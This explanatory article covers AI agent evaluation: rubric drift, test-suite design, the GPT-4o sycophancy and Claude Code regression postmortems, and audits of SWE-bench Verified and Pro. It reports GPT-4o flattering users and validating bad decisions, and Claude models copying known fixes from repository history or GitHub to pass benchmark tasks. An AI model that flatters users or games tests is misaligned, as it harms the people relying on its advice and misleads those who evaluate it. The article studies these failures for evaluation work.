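Suppose the shop's manager writes a rubric that requires the right refund, a polite tone and a clear explanation. The first 20 transcripts look fine. In the next one, the agent correctly refunds an order but adds that the money will arrive "by tomorrow", which the bank does not guarantee. The manager had not thought about when refunds arrive, and now adds a rule against promising a date. Two of the earlier transcripts that passed contain similar promises and now fail, so the agent's score falls even though the agent has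 not changed.

A team that revises its rubric therefore has to grade the old outputs again before comparing old scores with new ones. It should also ask why a standard changed. The manager's new rule reflects a real risk to customers, but a reviewer who has read a hundred long-winded replies might start to accept them just because they are familiar. Informal judgement can drift in the same way, and nobody would notice without a record of the earlier standard.

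Criteria drift partly supports both sides of the dispute. The critics are right that a team cannot fully specify quality before it has seen the product at work, but that is a reason to read outputs before and after writing rules, not to avoid writing them. Criteria drift also qualifies Anthropic's advice to write tests for planned features before an agent can perform them, because such tests may be incomplete. They are still useful because two engineers can read the same specification and expect different behaviour in an unusual case, and writing the test reveals the disagreement.

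### Turning failures into a test suite

Husain and Shankar's method starts with a reviewer reading about 100 transcripts of real use and writing one note on each, according to *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders* (Lenny's Wisdom, 2025), a digest of their podcast appearance. The reviewer notes the earliest error, since later errors often follow from it. If the refund agent opened the wrong order and then quoted the wrong price, the reviewer would note that it opened the wrong order. The reviewer stops when further transcripts reveal no new kinds of failure.

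Husain and Shankar recommend giving this first reading to one expert in the subject, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", instead of a committee. This makes the notes consistent and the work quick, but it also builds one person's blind spots into the tests. They advise against using a language model for the reading, because a model has too little information about the product to recognise when the product behaves wrongly. For example, it might approve an assistant's offer of an apartment viewing to a prospective tenant on a day when the building does not offer viewings.

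Next, a language model can help sort the notes into a handful of categories, and the team counts how often each occurs. Perhaps 30 of the shop's 100 notes concern orders with two payment cards and only two concern tone, so the team knows to start with the payment problem. Some faults need no test because they come from a line missing from the prompt, which an engineer can add.

The team turns the important failures into tasks. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks a good start and finds that teams often delay starting because they think they need hundreds. Besides transcripts, it suggests using the support queue, reported bugs and the checks developers already make by hand before each release. The tasks that affect users most should come first.

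Anthropic considers a task good if two experts, working separately, would agree on whether a trial passed. Everything the grader checks should also follow from the instructions. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical work on a computer, found that an agent could do the work correctly and still fail if a task asked for a script without saying where to save it and the grader looked in only one place. To catch such faults, Anthropic writes a reference solution, a known correct result that must pass every grader. If a capable model fails a task in all 100 trials, Anthropic first suspects that the task is faulty.

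Like Anthropic's web search tests, the suite needs cases where a behaviour is wrong as well as cases where it is right. For example, Claude Code's system prompt used to include a rule that the agent should always verify its work after changing a user interface. Verification is worthwhile for a new checkout page, but wastes time if the user wants one word on a button changed. If all the tasks involved large changes, an agent that always followed the rule would score perfectly.

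Husain and Shankar prefer to grade with LLM judges that each check for one specific kind of failure and answer pass or fail. They expect a typical product to need only four to seven such judges. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, since an agent that identifies the customer and the problem but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. Evaluators can combine the two approaches by giving each part its own pass-or-fail check. Anthropic also lets a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence, so it does not have to guess.

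A test suite built from past failures contains a much higher proportion of difficult cases than ordinary use does. Its score is useful for comparing versions of the agent, but to estimate how often customers meet an error, the team needs a random sample of live conversations. An agent that passes 60% of the suite isn't necessarily giving 40% of customers bad service, and one that passes 100% may still often fail in new ways.

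The suite also needs an owner. Anthropic tried several arrangements and found it most effective to have a dedicated team maintain the testing software while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks. It also encourages product managers and salespeople to contribute tasks, using Claude Code to write the code. New incidents are added to the suite, as are harder tasks to supplement those that every version now passes. Someone must also keep reading transcripts to notice when the team's own standards have changed. Better tools may not make this work much easier. Wu said Anthropic had considered building evaluation tools for customers but concluded that the main constraint was the time and skill needed to write good tests.

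### Descript, Bolt and Qodo

Anthropic's guide supports its advice with the experience of three companies. One is Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, the kind of product the AgentOps essay used to show how subjective quality is. Its team judged quality by whether the agent avoided breaking anything, did what the user asked, and did it well. People graded the results at first, then LLM judges took over, using criteria written by the product team, with periodic checks by people. Descript now runs separate suites to measure quality and to catch regressions. The listing for *Evals for subjective, stateful agents*, a talk by two Descript engineers (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026), describes a system that replays real users' projects and reports on quality, cost and speed within six hours of a model change.

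Descript's first two demands are much easier to test than the third. Editors may disagree about whether the finished video is good, but there is a definite answer to whether the agent deleted the wrong clip. A team can therefore test much of a subjective product without settling questions of taste. Anthropic does not report how often Descript's judges agree with its users on those questions.

Bolt, whose agent builds web apps, started testing only after the agent was in wide use. Within three months it had a system that analysed the generated code, used other agents to try the apps in a browser, and used LLM judges to check whether the agent had followed instructions. Bolt's experience supports relying on informal judgement at first, since the company attracted its users without such a system. It also suggests that starting late need not do serious harm, though Anthropic warns that tests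 get harder to build the longer a team waits, because the team then has to work out what the product was meant to do from the live version.

Qodo, a code-review startup, was misled by its own tests. They gave a model one attempt at each short coding problem, and Claude Opus 4.5 looked unimpressive on them. According to Anthropic, the model's gains were on longer, more complex tasks, which the tests did not include. Qodo then built a new set of tests in which agents work through many steps. A few days of ordinary use on long tasks might have revealed the gains sooner, which is a good reason for a team with a test suite to keep using its own product.

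Anthropic chose these examples, and it sells models to companies like these. It also says that teams with evals can adopt a new model in days while others need weeks, and faster adoption brings Anthropic revenue. The advice may still be right, and much of it matches what Husain and Shankar recommend. But the guide includes no error rates from before and after the three companies built their tests, and no comparison with similar companies that did not build them.

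## Product failures that tests missed

Companies rarely publish error rates with their success stories, but after a public failure they sometimes explain which checks they ran and why those checks didn't stop the release. OpenAI published such an account in May 2025, and Anthropic did so in September 2025 and April 2026. In all three cases, user complaints helped expose problems that the company had not acted on before release.

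### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's review.

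OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also thought that user feedback probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

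Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of the model's personality and of skills such as maths and coding. It also ran safety evaluations, which could block a launch but mostly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, it gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage. The offline results generally looked good, and the A/B test users seemed to like the model. None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers at the company were studying related problems.

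The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who try each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the testers did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of rating to judge whether users were better off. A model trained to get good ratings would probably get more of them in the test, even if its advice had not improved. A user who gets enthusiastic support for a bad decision may click thumbs-up and regret the decision weeks later, after the test has ended.

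In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025), who writes about how companies train language models, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before releasing the update. He argues that so many measurements can give researchers false confidence that they have measured everything important. He also suggests that the updated model may have been a better assistant for most purposes and bad only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the favourable averages could have been accurate and still hidden a serious failure in those conversations.

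Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, considers letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks the biggest mistake. That is easier to see in hindsight. The testers' warning was vague, and OpenAI does not say how often testers have felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine. GPT-4o had received five major updates in about a year. If testers had disliked the feel of four of them, OpenAI could have learned very little from their unease about this one. Lambert notes that models often feel strange and that it can be hard to work out why.

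OpenAI watched early use for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. Afterwards it promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release and to publish fuller release notes for small updates.

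OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy before the incident. In such a test, a simulated user could confidently propose a plainly bad plan, and a grader could judge whether the model pointed out the problem. The expert testers' impressions gave OpenAI a reason to look for what its tests had left out, and once it knew that sycophancy was missing, it could test every later model for it.

### Claude, August and September 2025

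In early August 2025, some users reported that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run its models.

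A routing bug introduced on 5 August sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a new version that could take in much longer texts. The bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

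About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. This figure is much higher than 0.8% partly because programmers send many messages. If each request had independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 requests would have had about a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong kind of server. But the errors were clustered, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server. Some people therefore got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong, and their reports contradicted each other.

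A separate bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use Google's AI chips. Claude occasionally produced text that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining bug was in a compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips. Claude writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by calculating a probability for each possible token and choosing at random among the likely ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, and the compiler bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 accidentally hid the bug until late August 2025, when Anthropic's engineers fixed what they believed was the underlying cause and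 removed the workaround. The same prompt could work one time and fail the next, depending on unrelated details such as whether debugging tools were switched on.

Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also try the system themselves and release changes to a small group first. Anthropic says its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent might write a stray Thai character into a program, get an error when running it, and remove the character. A grader that checks only whether the finished program works would record a success, but the user would have waited longer and might have trusted the agent less.

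The faults were also too rare to change an average score much. Suppose a benchmark had 500 tasks, each needing one request, and 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers. About four tasks would be affected, and failing all four would lower the score by less than one percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Anthropic admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It also wasn't continuously testing the live systems that served users, so some tests may never have passed through the faulty routing.

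Reading users' conversations might have revealed the problem sooner, but Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can do so, especially if the user has not submitted the conversation as feedback. These rules left the engineers without many of the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs. Strict privacy rules also make it harder to follow the advice to start by reading 100 transcripts, because a company may be able to read only the conversations that users choose to report, which are not a random sample.

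Anthropic disclosed the faults in stages. Its first notice, which Willison reproduced, covered 56.5 hours of degraded quality in Claude Opus 4.1. On 9 September, Willison (2025) reported a later notice that listed two resolved bugs. On 12 September, Anthropic reversed the change behind the compiler bug for another model, Opus 3, because users had reported matching problems. Engineers had fixed the routing code on 4 September but did not finish deploying the fix across Anthropic's own platforms until 16 September. By then, the routing bug had lasted up to six weeks for some users.

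Anthropic then developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. It added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate method of finding likely tokens with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient. It also planned tools to help engineers investigate users' reports without weakening privacy.

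### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Complaints returned in 2026, this time about Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported that some heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". On 23 April Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), which attributes the complaints to three changes in its products. The underlying models had not changed, and customers who used them through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected.

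On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort made the agent slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic judged the loss worth accepting, but many users disagreed. The company explained the change in a message inside the product and made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. It restored high effort as the default on 7 April.

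On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug while trying to make old sessions cheaper to resume. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so Claude can see why it made each change. Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the software deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug also made sessions more expensive to process, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

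Several human and automated code reviews missed this bug, as did unit tests (which check small pieces of code), end-to-end tests (which run the whole product) and staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions idle for over an hour. Anthropic's staff were also running a server experiment that users did not have, which made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most terminal sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that outside users had. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April, after 15 days.

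Idle sessions, which Anthropic describes as a "corner case", were a normal part of some people's work. Willison (2026) had 11 such sessions open when he read the report, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in them than in recently started ones. A simple test for this bug could have marked a session as idle for an hour, sent three more messages, and checked with code that the new reasoning was still there. Someone would first have had to realise that idle sessions needed testing, and data on how customers used the product could have shown that.

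The third change, on 16 April, was meant to make Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy. Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task needed more. The company had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no regression. While investigating the complaints, its engineers ran a broader set of evaluations with individual lines of the prompt removed, and one evaluation showed that the instruction lowered performance by 3%. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

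Anthropic does not say how many evaluations it ran or how many tasks the 3% figure is based on. If a team runs enough tests, one of them will probably show a drop by chance. But the same test showed the drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Removing the line also had little downside, so Anthropic did not need strong proof before acting.

Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code and to run a broad test suite on every change to the system prompt. Changes that might reduce quality would be released gradually, after a longer period of observation. Anthropic also planned to improve its automated code reviewer. When engineers gave the reviewer the faulty code change and all the related code, it found the reasoning bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. This test was easier than daily review because the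 engineers already knew the change was faulty, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless changes the reviewer would also flag.

LeadDev quotes a consultancy's technology chief who welcomed the report but noted that it came about seven weeks after the first change. Anthropic says users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples enabled it to find and fix the problems.

### The analysis of 6,852 sessions

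One group of complaints included measurements. A user with the screen name benvanik (2026) used Claude to analyse 6,852 Claude Code session files from 30 January to 1 April 2026 and to write up the results as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a commentary by the developer of a set of coding tools, says that Stella Laurenzo, the AMD executive, filed the analysis on GitHub.

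The main measure was how many files Claude read for each file it edited. This ratio fell from 6.6 before mid-February to 2.0 in mid-March. Over the same period, the share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. A coding agent that edits without reading is more likely to break surrounding code or duplicate existing code. Because these measurements came from the transcripts, they could show a change in how the agent worked even when the finished code passed its tests.

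The analysis concluded that Anthropic had reduced the model's reasoning and then hidden the reduction by no longer displaying the reasoning to users. Claude Code did stop displaying it in early March. Cherny, Claude Code's creator, replied in the Hacker News thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates* (2026) that this affected only the display, not how much the model reasoned. Anthropic's April report does not list the change as a cause either, though outsiders cannot check this.

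Cherny named two other changes that could have reduced reasoning. On 9 February Claude Code adopted adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think on each turn, and in early March it lowered the default effort. Anthropic's report confirms the effect of the lower default but does not mention adaptive thinking. The report therefore supports the complaint that quality had fallen for some users, and one part of the proposed explanation.

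The report does not explain why the decline in these sessions began when it did. The ratio of reads to edits had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February. Anthropic lowered the default effort more than two weeks later, introduced the reasoning bug near the end of the period the analysis covered, and added the length limit after that period. The analyst also wrote in the *Issue* thread that the sessions ran at maximum effort with adaptive thinking switched off. If that was true throughout, neither of Cherny's explanations accounts for the early decline.

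Adaptive thinking may still have caused problems for other users. Cherny read five transcripts from a user who had set effort to high, and reported that Claude had invented facts, such as a version number, on turns where it did no reasoning but had been correct on turns where it reasoned deeply. He suspected adaptive thinking and said his team was investigating. *Thinking Depth Regression* suggests that the reasoning bug could have produced similar symptoms, or that closer study did not support Cherny's theory. Anthropic's report does not settle whether adaptive thinking was a cause.

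The change in the session files could also reflect a change in the user's work. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project, but in March they ran between five and ten or more, across ten projects. The 6% figure for the early period is based on only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in mid-March. The user had also merged 191,000 lines of code in one weekend during the earlier period. One commenter in the *Issue* thread suggested that adding code so quickly might have made the project very hard for any agent to maintain.

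The user wrote a script that detected phrases such as "good stopping point" and made Claude continue. It caught 173 cases in the 17 days after 8 March and none before. This is some of the weakest evidence in the analysis, because the user built the list of phrases from incidents of this behaviour. The list was bound to fit the later period better, and earlier sessions might have contained other phrases with the same meaning.

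The analysis also suggested that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy, because estimated reasoning varied more by time of day after early March. Some hourly figures came from very few samples, with only 13 for the hour after 1 a.m. In its report, Anthropic rules out a fault in the servers that run its models and says it never intentionally degrades them. Other heavy users in the same thread had noticed no decline, and several said they divided work into small steps and reviewed each one. The session files are good evidence that this user's experience changed, but weak evidence of the cause.

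### Staff impressions and users' complaints

| | GPT-4o, 2025 | Claude servers, 2025 | Claude Code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Training, including a reward for user approval | Routing, a server setting and token selection | Default effort, stored reasoning and the system prompt |
| Formal tests before release | Offline and A/B tests looked good | Benchmarks did not show the faults | A slight loss from lower effort; no sign of the other two faults |
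| Informal judgement before release | Some testers felt the model was off | No warning reported | Staff use did not reveal the reasoning bug |
| Who noticed after release | Users and OpenAI's own monitoring | Users | Users |
| Time to repair | About five days | Up to six weeks for the routing bug | 34, 15 and 4 days |
| Main changes afterwards | Sycophancy tests; behaviour can block a launch | More sensitive tests, run on live systems | Staff on the public version; broader tests of prompt changes |

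Expert testers gave OpenAI its only warning about GPT-4o, but Anthropic's staff did not find the reasoning bug through daily use. One reason is that OpenAI's testers tried the model the company was about to release and paid attention to how it behaved. Many of Anthropic's employees used a version of Claude Code that differed from the public one, so their satisfaction with it was poor evidence about the version customers had.

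OpenAI had faced the same difficulty with Codex, its coding agent. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) describes how the company responded to complaints that autumn by moving all its employees to the setup that outside customers used. The Codex team also removed more than 60 switches that turned features on or off for particular users, because each one could make two people's versions differ. Such steps make dogfooding more informative, but they would not reveal a fault that appears only in work the staff never do.

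Users' complaints were also informal judgements. In all three incidents users were right that something had gone wrong, but they were less reliable about the cause, because users can observe a product's behaviour but not what has changed on the company's servers. In both Claude incidents, some suspected that Anthropic had deliberately made its models worse to save money, which the company denied.

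### Regressions and complaints that nobody counts

Companies choose which failures to write about, and widespread public complaints make it hard to stay silent. They are unlikely to report a small regression that users never notice. They also control the evidence, so readers cannot check, for instance, Anthropic's statement that it does not reduce quality to cope with demand.

The reports also do not show how often tests succeed. If a company's tests stopped 97 of 100 harmful changes, the public might hear only about the other three, and the tests would look much worse than they were. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish how many changes their tests blocked. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate what share of regressions reach users, or whether that share fell after the companies improved their testing.

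Nobody counts unfounded complaints either. In April 2026 a post cited a fall in Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on the BridgeBench benchmark, from 83.3% to 68.3% within a week, as proof that the model had declined. The computer scientist Paul Calcraft found that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30, BeInCrypto reported. On the six tasks common to both tests, the scores were 87.6% and 85.4%. Anthropic had made Claude Code worse that spring, but this comparison was not evidence of it.

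The Codex investigation is a rare published example of a team looking into user complaints and finding no major fault. Users had reported a decline since September 2025, but the team saw no sign of it in its own use or in its main product statistics. Engineers tested different kinds of hardware, every recent version of the program and two months of prompt changes. They found smaller problems, including slightly worse results on older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages in fewer than 0.25% of sessions, but no large fault that would explain a steady decline.

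A change in how people worked may have been part of the explanation. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a summary, and the team's tests confirmed that performance fell as a session accumulated more summaries. A growing share of sessions used these summaries, so some users could have been getting worse results even if the model was as good as before. A test suite of short tasks would not have shown this.

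## Audits of public benchmarks

Anyone can download a public benchmark and examine its tasks and graders, but outsiders cannot check the private tests that OpenAI and Anthropic run before a release. Several groups have audited SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding agents, and its successor, SWE-bench Pro. AI companies quoted scores on both when announcing new models, before moving to newer tests.

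### SWE-bench Verified, 2024 to 2026

Each SWE-bench task starts from a real bug report or change request, called an issue, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The issues come from 12 open-source Python projects, whose programmers have already resolved them. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, or set of edits. It cannot see the tests that will grade the patch. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The others already pass on the old code and check that the patch has not broken anything else.

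The tests were written for the human fix, so they sometimes require things that are not in the issue. One issue was about a function that ignored a setting called "copy". To pass, an agent had to add a warning with the exact wording that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks for such problems. Three developers rated each task, and one serious objection was enough to remove it. They removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI published 500 of the rest in August 2024. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the gain did not come only from removing hard tasks.

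In June 2025 the screening still seemed to have worked well. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. They had examined 40 tasks that five leading systems had all failed, and judged 14 of them invalid.

The best scores on SWE-bench Verified passed 80% by late 2025, but progress had slowed, with scores rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports the company's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found that 59.4% of the tasks had material flaws in their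 tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model struggled with them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, so the total number of faulty tasks could be higher. If no agent could pass the 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%, only slightly above what the best models had already reached.

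The 16% is also higher than Brand and Denain's estimate. Their calculation covered only tasks that at most two of the five leading systems had solved, so it excluded any faulty task that most systems passed, for example by reproducing a memorized fix. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, which also provides evaluation services to AI developers, created SWE-bench Pro. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages, and the fixes are often longer than those in SWE-bench Verified. Each task includes a written list of requirements to make the grading fairer. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it had adopted the benchmark for its public dashboard. In eight months, the best score on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

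The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a user of the forum LessWrong objected in a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. The user had audited 100 randomly chosen tasks with Claude's help and found that many tests barely checked the requested feature. A commenter who had audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

In May 2026 the startup Datacurve published another audit. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, Datacurve chose 30 random Pro tasks, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had an LLM judge decide whether each patch solved the problem. The judge found that Pro's grader had rejected a correct patch in 24% of the trials it reviewed and accepted a wrong one in 8.5%. Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, and relied on the judge's verdicts without human reviewers,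 so its error rates are less certain than its examples.

OpenAI then audited Pro and published the results in July as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents with access to the code investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision on each, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

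If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have passed them because the tests were too weak, or by guessing, remembering or looking up what the tests required. OpenAI's models compete on these benchmarks, so the company has an interest in which ones people trust. However, Scale AI's staff later confirmed many of the same kinds of fault.

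*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired the benchmark. They had 23 engineers spend 404 hours checking the tasks that two AI-assisted audits had flagged. When they reworded a task, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix had to solve it from the new text. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. The repaired and discarded tasks make up 66% of the original benchmark, but this figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%. In more than half of the repaired tasks, the main change was to the grading software or the environment, for example to stop the grader from running irrelevant tests.

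### Memorised and copied answers

A benchmark is contaminated if its tasks or answers are in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its issues and fixes are public, and AI companies train models on public code. OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task required a setting named "edit_only", which the issue did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the project the task came from, had added a setting with that name around version 4.1.

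OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over as many as 15 turns per task. Those three models could each reproduce the human fix, or exact details of the description, for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID. GPT-5 had seen the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks.

These results show that all three models had seen some of the answers, but not how many points this added to each model's score, and OpenAI gives no figure for that. The effect could differ between models, so a lead of a few points might reflect more memorized answers rather than better programming.

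An agent can also find an answer during the test. Pro's test environments contained each project's full edit history, including the fix. Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 copied the fix in more than 12% of the trials it reviewed. These trials made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this. Copying a fix does not show that an agent can write one, although using an existing fix would be sensible in ordinary programming work.

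Deleting the history was not enough, because agents could still go online. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, about two-thirds, so counting every copied answer as a failure would have underestimated its ability. In V2, agents can connect only to the model that runs them. This stops them from looking up answers, but not from using answers the model has already memorized.

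### Right answers rejected and wrong ones accepted

OpenAI's engineers found that 35.5% of the audited Verified tasks had tests that required a particular implementation. In one, the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentioned, so an agent that solved the problem with a differently named function would still fail. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out. For example, one human fix resolved three issues with a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three, but the agent received the description of only one.

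Besides the overly precise grader described earlier, CORE-Bench had some ambiguous tasks and some whose randomness made the original results impossible to reproduce exactly, according to Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after both the repairs and the switch to the looser harness, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

An unfair grader can also favour one model over another. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, found that some tasks in one of its own benchmarks asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction, including Claude, scored lower than models that ignored it.

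Audits that start from failed tasks mostly find graders that are too strict, so finding lenient ones requires checking patches that passed. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier studies that did this. In one, 12.75% of an agent's patches were wrong but passed the original SWE-bench tests. In the other, an average of 7.8% of the passing patches on SWE-bench Verified were wrong.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a higher rate in *SWE-ABS* by strengthening the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They added tests for code that the existing ones did not reach, then generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests to catch them. The new tests rejected about 20% of the passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

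Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that 53 of the 500 tasks in *SWE-ABS* at first had new tests that depended on details of the human fix. Yu and colleagues revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation, but some of the remaining rejections could still be unfair.

Two Pro tasks from the software project Flipt show how a wrong or weak test gets into a benchmark. In one, Flipt's programmers had mistakenly made the "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of", and their tests expected the wrong result. They later corrected the mistake, but Pro kept the old tests, so a correct patch would fail. The other task asked for a cache, which stores data for later use. Its tests checked only how the code handled errors, so a cache that never stored anything could pass.

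### Passing code that maintainers would not merge

A patch can solve an issue in an open-source project and still be unsuitable for the project. The maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into the code, also consider whether a change is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. SWE-bench's tests do not check these qualities.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects. Its patches passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 patches by hand and found none ready to merge. The four that had passed the tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work on average, about a third of the time the maintainers' own work had taken. All four lacked adequate tests for the new code, and three had poor documentation.

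That study was small, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) improved on it. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR still found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, and that the share they would merge was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

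METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rejection rate may not apply to current models. But a team that takes a score of 60% to mean that an agent can finish 60% of its issues would be making the mistake that METR measured.

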